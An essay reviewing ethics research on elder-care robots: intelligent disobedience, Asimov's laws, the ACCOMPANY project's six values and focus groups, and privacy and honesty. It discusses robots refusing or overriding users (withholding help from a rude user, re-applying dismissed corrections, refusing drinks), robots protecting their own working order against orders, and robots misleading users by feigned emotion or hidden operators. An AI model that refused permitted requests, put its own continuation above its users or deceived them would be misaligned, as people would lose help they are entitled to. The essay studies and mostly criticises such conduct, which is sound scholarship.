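Trainers teach guide dogs to disobey a command that would endanger their handler, such as one to step in front of a car. Roboticists call this intelligent disobedience. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023) propose it for a robot that fetches things for care home residents. They wrote their paper, *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, for an ethics challenge at ICRA, a large robotics conference.

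Their resident, Mohammed, has respiratory problems and depression. He misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax and to bring his bag from another room, and the bag may contain cigarettes. The robot decides in five steps:

1. It starts from global objectives that don't change, in this case the health and safety of the people in the home.
2. It identifies what Mohammed wants now, which is to relax.
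3. It works out how he means to do so. It offers gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. It checks this plan against the global objectives. Smoking could worsen his breathing, though refusing him could worsen his depression.
5. It looks for a way to resolve the conflict. It declines to fetch the bag and suggests gum, meditation or a talk with a nurse. A visitor who asked for the same thing might hear only that the home forbids smoking.

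Paster and colleagues report no test results. They propose a computer simulation in which the robot would only have to report whether it fetches the bag. They also suggest an online game, with one player as the resident and another as the robot, and a live version that people would act out before filling in a questionnaire.

The third step is shaky. Suppose the robot starts by thinking it equally likely that Mohammed wants cigarettes or his phone. Suppose also that he would insist on the bag 90% of the time if he wanted cigarettes and 60% of the time if he wanted the phone. These figures are invented. Once he insists, the probability that he wants cigarettes is

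(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

A robot that refused on this evidence would keep a man from his own phone in four cases out of ten. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might hold a phone. The robot could ask him what he wants from the bag.

If Mohammed does want a cigarette, the comparison with a guide dog fails. The handler can't see the car and doesn't want to be hit, so the dog is helping her do what she wants. Mohammed presumably knows what smoking does to his lungs. Paster and colleagues concede that they assume he shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke if free to choose. Depression doesn't by itself remove his capacity to decide.

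The ban on smoking is a better reason to refuse, because smoke and fire affect other residents. But the ban applies equally to the visitor, and it prohibits smoking in the home rather than having one's own bag. A sensible care worker would probably bring the bag and remind him of the rule.

Paster and colleagues also say that their framework gives no explicit guidance for several users with conflicting aims. Like the Second Law, it would therefore not settle whether the robot should obey the woman or her nurse when they disagree.

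Reuth Mirsky, a member of the team, has since developed the idea in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025). Mirsky distinguishes intelligent disobedience from rejecting a single command, because the robot also considers the plan that the command serves. For example, even if the next turn is safe, a guide robot might suggest another route because the current one leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. This could be very useful, but the further ahead a robot looks, the more it has to guess what the person intends.

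Mirsky would set clear limits, leave ultimate control with human designers, and begin with cases in which people and machines fully share their objectives. Robots that take over from people mostly do so in navigation, where the goals are clear and the sensors reliable. Mirsky notes that in surgery, education and mental health, social and ethical considerations encourage designs that err towards compliance. Mohammed's request is more like a mental health case than a navigation one.

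In one of Mirsky's examples, a grammar checker corrects a critical error in a legal document even though the user has dismissed the correction. This goes too far, because the document is the user's and the user may have had a reason for dismissing the correction. A robot that kept reminding the woman after she had told it to stop would make the same mistake. She must be able to overrule the robot herself, whatever control its designers keep.

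### "The Bicentennial Man"

Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) shows how obedience can endanger a robot. Andrew, a household servant with a talent for carving wood, wins the right to keep his earnings and then his legal freedom, but he still has to follow the Three Laws. On his way to the library, he meets bullies who order him to undress and then to take himself apart. He has to obey because the Second Law outranks the Third, and the First Law forbids him to hurt them in self-defence. A member of the family he serves arrives in time to save him.

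In *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues from this story that the laws are unsatisfactory whether or not robots have moral standing. A robot has moral standing if its interests count for their own sake. Anderson later helped to design a program for deciding when to remind patients about medication.

If a robot has moral standing, the laws make it a slave. Andrew seems to enjoy his work, knows that he is a robot and wants to be free, so he meets most of the tests for moral standing that philosophers have proposed. Anderson accepts that it would be very hard to show that a real robot had any of these qualities.

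If it doesn't, she turns to the philosopher Immanuel Kant, who thought that animals had no moral standing either. Her argument goes as follows:

1. People may use animals for human purposes, because animals have no moral standing.
2. But cruelty to animals makes people harder towards one another, and kindness to animals makes them kinder.
3. So people have a duty not to mistreat animals, which they owe to humanity and not to the animals themselves.
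4. The same applies to a robot that sufficiently resembles a human being in how it looks or functions.
5. The Three Laws permit people to mistreat such a robot.
6. So the laws are unsatisfactory even for robots without moral standing.

On Kant's view, people may make the robot work for them as long as they don't mistreat it. Anderson doesn't conclude that they must treat it as a human being.

The fifth step is too strong. The Three Laws bind only robots, so a town could build them into every robot and still fine anyone who smashed one. In the journal version, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), Anderson concedes that the laws strictly give humans no permissions, but replies that people would naturally take them as a licence if there were no other moral principles about robots. That is plausible, but it supports adding a rule for people as much as changing the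 rules for robots.

The second step is a claim about psychology, and Anderson's only example of cruelty spreading from a robot to a person comes from the story, in which the bullies go on to insult Andrew's rescuer. But people who would order a robot to take itself apart were probably unpleasant already. To test the claim, researchers would have to let some people abuse a robot, prevent others from doing so, and compare how the two groups then treated human beings, but Anderson cites no such experiment.

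How much Kant's argument matters for assistive robots depends partly on the robot. Few people would see much of themselves in a motorised walking frame, but they might in a robot that chats with them every day for years. Draper and Sorell asked older people about a robot that refuses a rude user. Even with a companion robot, a resident with dementia who swears at it may be frightened rather than cruel, and withholding help to teach him manners would harm him. Kant's argument might justify a robot's declining to join in a humiliating game, but not its leaving a rude man without dinner.

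Obedience alone also doesn't amount to slavery. Human carers follow instructions but aren't slaves, because they can refuse degrading orders and resign. Andrew can't do either while the Three Laws bind him. If anyone builds a robot with moral standing, letting it refuse a few dangerous orders won't be enough to answer Anderson's objection.

### Keeping the robot in working order

An order to destroy a robot can hurt people who depend on it, whether or not the robot itself matters. Suppose a visiting child tells an older woman's robot to drive into a pond. The Second Law overrides the Third, so the robot obeys. If she falls that night, she may have no way to call for help. Briggs and colleagues make a similar point about an order to walk off a cliff. If the order is a mistake, the robot's objection alerts the person who gave it. If the order is malicious, refusing it protects the robot's owners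 and anyone else who wants to keep the robot.

A defender of Asimov could rightly reply that the First Law already covers the pond, because losing the robot may allow a human to come to harm. But almost every order uses some battery or wears down some part, which slightly raises the chance that the robot will be unable to help when the woman needs it. Strict priority then causes the same problem as it did with the box of photographs.

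In the hill walk example, the risk to the woman may be small. Suppose the path has a 2% chance of breaking the robot while it carries her bag, and repairs take ten days. At two falls a year, she can expect about 2 × 10/365, or 0.055, falls in ten days. The chance that the walk leaves her without a robot during a fall is therefore about 0.02 × 0.055 = 0.0011, or one in 900. Under the Third Law, this risk can't override her order, but under a strict reading of the First Law it could. She might reasonably take the robot with her and wear an alarm pendant if the robot breaks.

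IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* remarks that the Tufts robot switches the Second and Third Laws, since it ignores orders that would harm it. The robot switches them only partly, because it agreed to walk once a person promised to catch it. It protects itself by default but obeys if a person deals with the danger. That suits a home much better than strictly ranking either law above the other.

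Briggs and colleagues blame poor communication for the trouble on Mercury in "Runaround". In their rewritten version, Speedy reports the corrosive vapours over the radio, Donovan explains that the men may die without the selenium, and Speedy goes ahead. The robot still gives some weight to its own safety, but it tells somebody about the conflict while there is time to resolve it.

The woman's robot can do the same on a smaller scale. If she asks for music late at night when its battery is low, it can warn her that playing music may leave it without enough power to call for help before morning, and then play the music if she still wants it. She could also switch it off for the evening, because she would be giving up only her own protection.

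In a care home with twenty residents, one resident can't make that choice for the other nineteen. The staff would need to reserve some of the robot's battery and time so that no single resident's orders could use it all. Keeping the robot in working order would then take priority over a trivial request, though not over an emergency. If somebody is falling and the robot can safely catch her, it should, even if that breaks its arm.

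## Six values for care robots, and what older people made of them

Designers need some idea of what a robot is for to decide whether it should obey an older woman, interrupt her or save its battery for later. Sorell and Draper proposed one while working on ACCOMPANY (Acceptable Robotics Companions for Ageing Years), a three-year European project that began in late 2011 and adapted Care-O-bot 3 as a home companion. The robot's intended user lived alone and thought clearly, but her physical health and memory were starting to decline.

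The robot was supposed to learn its user's routine, so that if she usually woke at nine, it would bring her morning drink then. It could also tell her apart from other people in the home and give more weight to her orders than to a visitor's. In the dispute over the tablet reminders, such a robot would have obeyed the woman rather than the nurse.

Sorell and Draper thought that a robot of this kind could also provide "presence", meaning that a person with it no longer feels alone. A child may get this from a cuddly toy but not from a bed. They doubted that presence justified the robot's price. They thought a mixture of alarms, video calls and simpler robots might do more good, and they favoured low-tech equipment until Care-O-bot became much cheaper.

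### The six values

The University of Warwick publicised their proposal in August 2014, in *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics supplemented for 21st century care robots*. It lists six values for designers to build into a robot's programming and hardware:

- **Autonomy:** being able to set one's own goals in life and choose the means.
- **Independence:** being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or material resources.
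- **Enablement:** having the means to realise one's goals and choices, or having access to them.
- **Safety:** being able to avoid pain or harm readily.
- **Privacy:** being able to do what one has chosen without anyone watching.
- **Social connectedness:** regularly seeing or talking to the people one is close to, and being able to meet new people safely if one wants to.

Autonomy and independence are easy to confuse. Sorell and Draper give the example of a man who chooses a life at sea but can live it only if a shipping company hires him. He has autonomy because the choice is his own, but he would need his own boat to be independent. A robot can help an older person be more independent by making up for weak legs, but it can't make up for a lack of money.

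Calling the six values a supplement to Asimov's laws is a little generous, because they are meant to guide design, and none is an instruction that a robot could follow. Two months after the publicity, Draper and Sorell (2014) still presented their work to the European Commission as tentative, in *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework*.

The definitions also shifted. In the original list, safety is something the older person can do. In their later paper on the focus groups, Draper and Sorell define it as insulation from sources of harm, whether through her own choices or other people's interventions. A handrail makes her safer in both senses, but a locked front door does so only in the later one. The original definition therefore fits much better with putting autonomy first.

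### Why autonomy comes first

Sorell's main reason for giving autonomy priority is that older people deserve the same choices as other adults. Sorell and Draper add that autonomy can organise the other values. Social connectedness, for example, is usually good for people's health, but an older woman needs contact with people she wants to see. Contact she hasn't chosen may just let busybodies intrude on her life.

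Safety fits this pattern less well. A net protects a trapeze artist whether or not she asked for one, and protection from serious injury is often worth having even when someone else imposes it. This is probably why most of the exceptions Sorell and Draper allow involve danger to life or health. The others are lack of capacity and, more doubtfully, high dependence on carers.

Sorell and Draper also needed a way to choose between the robot's roles. As a companion, Care-O-bot resembles the paid companions of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century England. Their employers' whims counted for more than their own, but it was unseemly to treat them roughly. A servant obeys and keeps quiet about the household, while a nurse has ideas of his or her own about how much help to give. When these roles conflict, Sorell and Draper would normally let the older person's choice decide.

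### The focus groups

The researchers wanted to know whether older people and carers would recognise the six values and give autonomy the same priority. They held 21 focus groups with 123 participants in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Informal carers were mostly relatives, friends or neighbours, and professional carers included care workers, nurses and managers. The table gives the number of participants, with the number of groups in brackets.

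| Country | Older people | Informal carers | Professional carers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 19 (3) | 15 (3) | 18 (3) | 52 (9) |
| Netherlands | 10 (2) | 11 (2) | 14 (2) | 35 (6) |
| United Kingdom | 26 (4) | 4 (1) | 6 (1) | 36 (6) |
| Total | 55 (9) | 30 (6) | 38 (6) | 123 (21) |

These figures come from Draper, Sorell and colleagues, in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*. Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) count one fewer Dutch professional in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*. Only ten of the carers were British. About four in five participants were women, including all but one of the professionals. The recruiters looked for older people who lived at home, received home care and had no cognitive decline, so the groups give little guidance on users with dementia.

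Each group discussed invented scenarios, which the researchers wrote to bring the values into conflict:

- Marie, 78, has leg ulcers and should move about to help them heal. The robot suggests walks to the window, but she stays in her chair, has it fetch her water, and tells her nurse that she is moving more.
- Frank, 89, uses the robot to talk about fishing with one old friend, about once a month. His daughter wants it to encourage him to join an online fishing forum, but he says that he is too old to make new friends.
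- Nina, 70, has been irritable since a stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says "please" and "thank you", and she wants somebody to reprogram it.
- Louis, 75, falls about once a week and plays online poker through the robot. His daughters-in-law want it to report every fall and block the poker site.

Facilitators ran the discussions in local languages, using a shared list of prompts. They recorded and transcribed every discussion, then translated one French and one Dutch transcript for each type of group. Draper and Sorell separately coded these six translations and the six British transcripts, marking passages related to the six values and looking for other themes. After they had agreed on the coding, French and Dutch colleagues coded the remaining nine transcripts.

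Draper and Sorell report that participants recognised all six values and added no entirely new ones. This is weak support for the list, because Draper and Sorell built the scenarios around it and coded many of the answers themselves. They concede that the choice of scenarios almost certainly biased the results. Their evidence about priorities is more persuasive, since participants gave safety more weight than the researchers had expected.

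All three types of group thought that old age alone was no reason to take away a person's choices, though they gave less weight to the choices of people who were losing mental abilities. They generally welcomed reminders to take medicine, and thought that a robot couldn't replace human company.

The three groups differed more on what to do when an older person won't change her mind. Older participants looked for compromises but tended to think her wishes should prevail if nobody could find one. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Professionals were less ready to concede, partly because they had other clients to look after. One said that Louis would have to accept fall alerts as the "bare minimum" if he wanted support at home.

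Draper, Sorell and colleagues report in *Ethical dimensions of human-robot interactions in the care of older people* that carers and older people also disagreed about how readily older users would accept such technology. One Dutch carer predicted that their father would say "switch that device off". The older participants mostly accepted the idea of a robot and objected to particular things it might do. But someone who would reject a robot probably wouldn't volunteer for a focus group about it, so the carer may have been right about their father.

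### When Louis falls

Louis can usually get up with the robot's help. Once he couldn't, so he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law then took turns sitting with him for several days. He still doesn't want them to rush over whenever he falls.

The predominant view in every group was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if Louis objected. Some participants pictured the robot as a person standing idly by while he lay there. Their reaction is close to Asimov's inaction clause, but they applied it only to serious harm and wanted to give Louis a chance to get up first. One Dutch professional suggested an alarm if he stayed in the same spot for ten minutes. Most groups favoured a compromise in which Louis could adjust the delay within narrow limits and perhaps choose who got the alert, but couldn't turn the alert off completely.

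If the robot waited ten minutes before reporting a fall, it could spare Louis and his family a lot of trouble. He falls about 52 times a year, and a robot that reported every fall would call his family out each time. Suppose he fails to get up within ten minutes after one fall in 26 (an invented figure). With the delay, the robot would call them out about twice a year, and he still wouldn't spend hours on the floor if somebody came promptly.

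For the invented 82-year-old's robot, this becomes the rule "If she is still down after ten minutes, call the person she has chosen." She has fallen only twice in the past year, so the rule would rarely bother her. But suppose she slips in the kitchen, feels no pain, and tells the robot she wants to rest before trying again to get up. After ten minutes it would call her neighbour, even though she has capacity and has clearly told it she wants to rest first.

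The robot would do better to ask her again after ten minutes and wait if she still says no. But her refusal shouldn't hold indefinitely. After three hours on a cold floor she may be ill or confused, and what she said at the start is no longer good evidence of what she wants. The groups were right to want a limit, but they didn't agree on one, saying only that help should come before the person suffers harm.

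The rule also works badly outdoors. If she stops for a picnic on her hill walk, a robot that checks only whether she has moved will call her neighbour while she is still eating.

Draper and Sorell would apply the same thinking to taking medicine, so a robot might alert someone if missed doses became dangerous. They recognise that other competent adults can ignore medical advice without a machine reporting them. One missed tablet wouldn't justify an alert about the 82-year-old. Her doctor would have to say how many missed tablets would, and even then she might have decided to stop taking them.

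Participants were more willing to let Louis take risks with his money. Many thought he could spend it as he liked, but some wanted to limit his stakes so that he could still pay his bills. One older British participant compared the robot's offer of poker to a nurse suggesting a game. A servant, by contrast, would fetch the cards. The six values don't determine whether the robot is like a nurse or a servant, so people who agree on all six can still disagree about the poker.

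### Fetching a drink for Marie

Bedaf and colleagues used Marie's scenario to ask whether a robot may refuse an order to help its user keep her abilities. They describe a "care gap" between what an older person can do for herself and what living at home requires. By fetching Marie's water, the robot fills part of that gap, but it may widen the gap over time if she loses abilities she no longer uses.

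If the kitchen is ten metres from her chair and she has six drinks a day, fetching them herself would mean walking 120 metres a day, or about 44 kilometres a year. No single trip makes much difference, so a robot that considers each order separately will nearly always have a good reason to obey.

Several professionals had met clients who saw no reason to do things for themselves when somebody else was there to do them. One tells clients that they are paying her to help them do things, which they dislike hearing because they think they are paying her to do things for them. The older people's groups didn't raise the loss of independence when they discussed Marie. They were more concerned about control, and some worried that she would become dehydrated if the robot refused to bring her water. An older participant in Birmingham pointed out that the robot wouldn't know whether her leg was worse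 that day or she had a hangover.

Bedaf and colleagues conclude that potential users may prefer a robot that obeys, even if this somewhat reduces their independence later. However, an older participant in Hertfordshire who had spent four months in a chair said that people in that position need somebody to make them get up. Some older participants wanted the user to stay in control but thought that once she had agreed to the robot, she should keep to what she had agreed, even if the robot nagged.

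The main finding suggests this rule: "Bring the drink when she asks. You may suggest once that she comes with you, at a time that suits her." The 82-year-old has a good reason to accept, because she needs strong legs for the hill. If she is watching a film, the robot should wait until it ends. But if she declines every day for a year, she may lose the walks she cares about most, even though the robot has respected her wishes throughout.

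She could avoid this by deciding in advance. On Sunday she might tell the robot to leave the morning coffee to her all week. If it reminds her on Thursday, it is following her own order, which she can cancel if her knee hurts. It should leave water within reach either way.

Reminders raise a similar problem, since someone who relies on an alarm may stop using her memory. Draper and Sorell suggest a robot that checks whether she has taken her pill and speaks only if she hasn't. This gives her a chance to remember and avoids prompting a second dose, but the robot has to watch what she does.

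### A rude user

The idea for Nina's robot came from researchers in Siena, who had designed a touch-sensitive tablet for Care-O-bot. The user could squeeze it hard to show that she needed something urgently. If she did this too often, a simple face on the screen looked annoyed. The researchers hoped this would keep an isolated person in the habit of being polite. In Nina's scenario the robot goes further and withholds its help.

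Many participants first wanted to know whether the stroke had caused Nina's rudeness. If it had, they thought that the people around her should tolerate it and the robot should obey. Draper and Sorell (2014) had left the cause uncertain in *Using Robots to Modify Demanding or Impolite Behavior of Older People*. Two cleaners had refused to keep working for Nina, and her daughter dreaded visiting, but Nina was usually polite to her friends. One Dutch professional took this to mean that she could control herself.

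When participants assumed that she could, they disagreed about the robot. Some supported it because a more pleasant Nina would keep her cleaners and see more of her daughter, and others because they disapproved of rudeness even to a machine. Opponents replied that the robot couldn't suffer, and a few thought it might give her a harmless outlet for her anger. Several people found it humiliating to make a woman of 70 say "please" to a machine. Another worry was that the robot would mistake an urgent request for a rude one.

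Draper and colleagues report that the older Dutch participants were more inclined to support the robot than those in France and Britain. Only ten older Dutch people took part, so this isn't much evidence of a national difference.

Draper and Sorell defend the robot's refusal in some circumstances. People recovering from a stroke often have to do things they find unpleasant, and Nina might agree to a rehabilitation plan that included relearning good manners. The robot would then be following a plan she had accepted. They regard this as more controversial than encouraging exercise, and say standing up to Nina is arguably a job for her daughter and the cleaners.

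The comparison with exercise is weak. A stroke patient may need practice to move her arm, but Nina is already polite when she wants to be. Draper and Sorell offer no evidence that saying "please" to a robot would make her kinder to her daughter.

They also notice that if the stroke makes Nina rude, her rudeness isn't a choice, so respect for her autonomy can't be the reason to put up with it. A better reason for the robot to help is that she needs it to, whether or not she can control her temper.

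The rule should therefore be that the robot never withholds help because of how the 82-year-old asks for it. If she falls in the bathroom and shouts an insult at it, the robot should help her without waiting for an apology, because shouting and hard squeezing can both be signs of an emergency. It should also fetch her coat when she snaps at it, since she needs the coat however she asks.

### Persuasion and agreements

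Most participants preferred persuading an older person to overruling her, but they doubted that a robot could do it well. A French professional thought that carers differ from machines in their ability to encourage people and explain things again. A robot can repeat itself indefinitely, which some people saw as useful and others as a way to wear a person down. Draper and Sorell conclude that a robot should be persuasive rather than persistent.

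Some of the participants' suggestions involved deception rather than persuasion. To interest Frank in the fishing forum, a British participant would have shown it to him once and then backed off, while a French participant would have pretended to open it by accident. Frank could refuse in both cases, but the French participant would have hidden the attempt to interest him.

Even friendly encouragement can be patronising. Draper and Sorell criticise the "let's do it together" approach when it ignores a person's reasons. Offering an arm helps someone who is afraid of tripping in the park, but offering to get wet with someone who dislikes walking in the rain doesn't address her objection. Under a rule based on this, the robot would ask why she doesn't want to go, respond once to that reason, and then stop. If the 82-year-old stays at home because the path is muddy, the robot could suggest a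 drier route, but it shouldn't offer to walk the muddy one with her.

Participants also tried to settle disputes by assuming that the older person had agreed to the robot's behaviour before it arrived. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," said one Dutch participant about Marie. Draper and Sorell would turn this assumption into a procedure:

1. The provider meets the older person, ideally face to face, and explains what the robot can do.
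2. They discuss which functions would be useful to her and when she can refuse to cooperate.
3. She tries living with the robot and perhaps tries living without it again.
4. If she often departs from the agreement, the provider shows her the evidence and discusses whether to change the terms or take the robot away.

Draper and colleagues compare taking back a robot that has done its job to returning crutches after a broken leg has healed. But they point out that a person who likes having the robot around has a reason to recover slowly. Dividing its functions among several simpler machines would help, because the person could then return the exercise coach and keep the machine that fetches things.

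An agreement also means little if the older person had no reasonable alternative. One British carer wanted older people to sign that they accepted the robot instead of a care home. Such a signature shows only that the person would rather have the robot than move. *Identification and discussion of relevant ethical norms* (Draper and Sorell, 2012) had already mentioned the worry that "this or nothing" offers could undermine genuine willingness.

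Suppose the 82-year-old agrees in January that the robot should refuse to fetch drinks before noon, and in June she changes her mind. If the provider lent her the robot to keep her active, it may be fair for the provider to ask for it back. But the robot shouldn't keep refusing her in her own home, because she still has capacity and is entitled to reconsider. An earlier agreement is more useful when she can't make a decision. If she has a high fever and doesn't know where she is, what she said in January about whom to call is probably the best guide.

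### What the list leaves undecided

A complete ranking of the six values would determine which takes priority in each of the 15 possible pairs. Putting autonomy first does this only for the five pairs that include it, and the exception for serious harm means safety can sometimes override autonomy. The other ten pairs have no general order, but this matters less than it might seem because the robot can often resolve these conflicts by asking its user.

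Conflicts between the values matter more when the 82-year-old can't say what she wants. If she is confused with a fever, a camera in her bedroom would make her safer but reduce her privacy. A video call from her daughter would give her company but also let her daughter see her in a state she might want to hide. The First Law would at least settle whether to use the camera, because it ranks preventing harm above everything else. With the six values, somebody has to decide how ill she must be before the robot turns it on.

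A ranked law can also give the right answer. In Nina's case, the Second Law requires the robot to obey her whatever her tone. This is the better answer, and it requires no discussion of her stroke. For Louis, the First Law would probably require the robot to report every fall and might require it to keep him in his chair. This answer is also clear, but few participants would have accepted it.

The scenarios left out homes where the robot serves more than one person, as Draper and Sorell acknowledge. Suppose the 82-year-old's sister moves in and wants the robot to wake her whenever the older woman gets up at night, but the older woman wants it to let her sister sleep. Both have mental capacity, so putting autonomy first doesn't determine whose wishes the robot should follow.

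## Privacy, honesty and human contact

Sorell and Draper's six values include privacy and social connectedness, but not honesty. Asimov's laws mention none of the three. A robot could film the invented 82-year-old in the bath, tell her it had missed her, and replace her home help without breaking the Three Laws, unless someone counted the results as harm. The First Law can even lead a robot to lie, as it did with Asimov's mind-reading robot.

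### What the robot may record

A reasonable rule on recording would be, "Record only what you need for a job the older person has agreed to, show them when you are recording, and delete the record when the job is done." Sharkey and Sharkey (2012), in *Granny and the robots*, propose part of this rule, that a robot should ask permission before it monitors anyone and make clear when it is doing so. They start from the right to privacy in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and see little reason to make an exception for older people.

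*Navigating autonomy, privacy, and ageism in robot home care with aged users* (Liedo, 2024) applies a similar concern to ROB-IN, a publicly funded Spanish project to develop a robot for older people who live at home, make their own decisions and receive some public home help. The robot would fetch things, help with calls to relatives and run exercises. It would also gather information about its user's health from her behaviour and routines. Liedo distinguishes intimate privacy, which is being left alone when one wants to be, from data protection, which is the proper handling of what the robot collects.

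An older person's sense of being watched may not match what data is collected about her. If a robot stands at the foot of her bed with its camera off, it collects nothing, but she may still feel watched. If a sensor in her kettle sends an insurer a record of when she makes tea, she feels alone while a company follows her day. Liedo argues that people need intimate privacy to reflect and to weigh information without pressure, so invading it can weaken a person's autonomy as well as annoy her.

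Liedo cites a study by Daseul Yang and colleagues, who found that people's sense of privacy depends on where a robot looks, how close it comes, and how clearly it shows what it is about to do. They recommend that the robot turn away when somebody is naked or seems to be having a private conversation. But the robot has to look at a person to find out that they are naked. It would be safer to keep it out of the bathroom and bedroom unless the older person calls it. The older person should also be able to send it away from anywhere else, as Liedo recommends.

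She would lose little if the robot deleted most of the record. A camera that ran all year would produce 8,760 hours of video. If the robot detected her two real falls, raised one false alarm a week, and kept only the ten minutes around each suspected fall, it would keep 54 clips, or nine hours, about a thousandth of the total. Liedo notes that protecting data can make it harder to adapt a robot to its user, but the robot could learn that she gets up at nine without keeping the video.

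### Coming into the room

The Sharkeys suggest that an older person might want a robot to do the equivalent of knocking and wait until she invites it in. *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults* (Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, 2024) draws on two earlier field studies at a senior living facility, where residents disagreed about this. In one study, residents planned and tried out small jobs for Stretch, a wheeled robot with a single arm, such as bringing the newspaper or a cup of ice. Some wanted it to knock and come straight in, some wanted it to announce itself as well, and others wanted it to wait for an answer. One resident pointed out that the robot would be no help if they had to get up to open the door.

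Waiting for an answer before entering protects privacy best, but a resident who has collapsed may be unable to give one. Suppose, to use invented figures, that out of 1,000 knocks she fails to answer 50 because she is asleep or isn't wearing her hearing aid, and one because she has collapsed. A robot that came in whenever it heard nothing would intrude 50 times for each emergency it found. If it knocked again more loudly, said that it was coming in and paused, most sleepers could object, and it would still reach someone on the floor within a minute or so.

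A resident's wishes may also conflict with the facility's rules for entering rooms. Stegner and colleagues observe that human carers sometimes bend these rules for a resident they know well, whereas a robot may have to follow them strictly. The resident's room could therefore become less private when a robot takes over some visits, even if the rules stay the same.

Whether a robot should come in also depends on who is visiting. When Stretch came in while a resident had a friend over, the two enjoyed talking about it, but Stegner and colleagues think that a resident might want it to come back later if she was with a nurse or social worker. They studied only one facility and call their findings preliminary. Still, even these few people disagreed, so one way of entering won't suit everyone.

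### Whom the robot may tell

The disclosure rule could be: "Don't tell anyone what you have recorded unless the older person gives permission, or urgently needs help and can't answer." This is close to what participants wanted in the ACCOMPANY project's focus groups. Draper and colleagues report that older participants had few objections to nurses and doctors getting health information from the robot, but were divided about relatives. One Dutch participant asked why Louis's daughters-in-law needed to hear what his doctor already knew. Most participants thought the information should stay under the older person's control or within a small, clearly defined group.

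The 82-year-old could give different permissions for different kinds of information. One possible set of choices, again invented, is this:

| Information | Who may have it | How long the robot keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets left in the box | The nurse | Until the nurse's next visit |
| Video of a suspected fall | Whoever answers the alarm | One day |
| Her position on the hill | Rescuers, if she needs them | Until she is home |
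| Conversations with friends | Nobody | The robot doesn't record them |

An older person may not want to know some of what the robot learns about her. Liedo thinks the health information it gives her should be relevant, easy for her to understand, and wanted, because she has a right not to know. Suppose the robot notices that she walks more slowly than she did six months ago. Asking whether she wants to hear about a change in her walking would reveal that there is one. So when the robot first arrives in her home, it should ask whether to report such changes to her, her doctor, both or neither.

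Controlling disclosure also closes a gap in Liedo's position on paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choices for her own good. Liedo argues that a robot should never do this to a competent adult by itself. If a woman salts her dinner against medical advice, the robot may not take the salt away. But Liedo leaves open whether a robot may take part in paternalism by people, subject to the ethical standards that apply to them. A robot that told the woman's daughter about the salt would not itself have interfered, but the daughter might then take the salt away. If the robot needs the woman's permission to tell anyone, her daughter can still argue with her about salt but can't use the robot to monitor how much she uses.

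The professional carers in the focus groups feared that the robot would monitor them and interfere with the care they gave. One Dutch professional thought that somebody could program it "to turn against me". Draper and colleagues reply that monitoring might raise standards and protect vulnerable people from bad care, so carers shouldn't be able to object on this ground.

Protecting the older person is a good reason for the robot to record when the risk is rough handling, which a frail person may be unable to report. It is a weaker reason to record a nurse who mentions her divorce while changing a dressing, and it doesn't apply to a friend who comes for tea. The robot should tell everyone in the room when it is recording. It could also film a treatment without sound.

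Permission is hardest to rely on when the older person forgets that she gave it. The Sharkeys point out that someone with Alzheimer's disease would probably forget that a robot was monitoring her and behave as if she were alone. Suppose the 82-year-old develops the disease after agreeing to a camera in the living room. A red light on the robot would no longer help her, because she wouldn't remember what it meant. The Sharkeys ask, but don't answer, whether her children should be able to sign away her privacy.

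An older woman's earlier agreement to a camera should still count, but only for the purpose she agreed to. If she accepted it to detect falls, her family can't use it to check what she eats. They should also replace the camera with something less revealing if they can. For example, a door sensor can report that the front door is open at three in the morning without showing what she is wearing.

### Ways of misleading her

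An honesty rule might require a robot to say nothing false and to claim no feelings it doesn't have. The robot's appearance can also mislead its user, but no instruction to the robot can prevent that, because it doesn't control how it looks.

False statements are the easiest to forbid. A robot shouldn't tell the woman that her daughter is worried about the missed tablet if the daughter knows nothing about it. But false beliefs about what the robot can do are often more dangerous, and she may form them without hearing a false statement. If she assumes that it can detect a fall in the garden, she may go out without her alarm pendant. Liedo would have the robot explain its limits when she asks for something it can't do, but she would never think to ask about the garden. The robot should tell her that it can't detect a fall there when she opens the back door.

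A robot can feign emotion without words. Sony's robot dog AIBO displays six "emotions", including happiness and sadness, with its tail, body and eyes. A warm manner isn't always a lie, since a recorded train announcement can sound cheerful without anyone thinking the train is pleased. Feigned emotion becomes a problem when an older person acts on it, for example by staying at home because the robot seems sad when she leaves.

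The Sharkeys think that people may welcome an appealing-looking robot into their homes where they wouldn't accept a surveillance camera, even though the robot may contain one. They also worry that a friendly or animal-like appearance leads people to overestimate how much a robot understands.

A hidden human operator may also control a robot. In *What helps, what hinders?*, focus groups discussing a robot for group therapy raised the concern that this would deceive people with dementia. They would think the robot could hold a conversation, when it really can't, and wouldn't know that a person was listening. A woman who told it a secret because she thought it was only a machine would have lost her privacy through this deception.

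### Does the pleasure depend on a mistake?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2002 that robot pets are unethical even if older people enjoy them. The Sharkeys set out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To benefit significantly from a robot pet, a person must delude herself, consciously or not, about her relationship with it.
2. People have a weak duty to themselves to see the world accurately.
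3. Someone who deludes herself in this way breaks that duty.
4. So it is unethical to design or make robots that presuppose or encourage the delusion.

The Sharkeys dispute the first premise. People may enjoy acting as if a robot understood them while knowing that it doesn't, much as they suspend disbelief at the theatre. A robot pet can also do good in ways that don't depend on a false belief about it. One 84-year-old man talked much more to his children after he was given an AIBO, because it gave them something to talk about.

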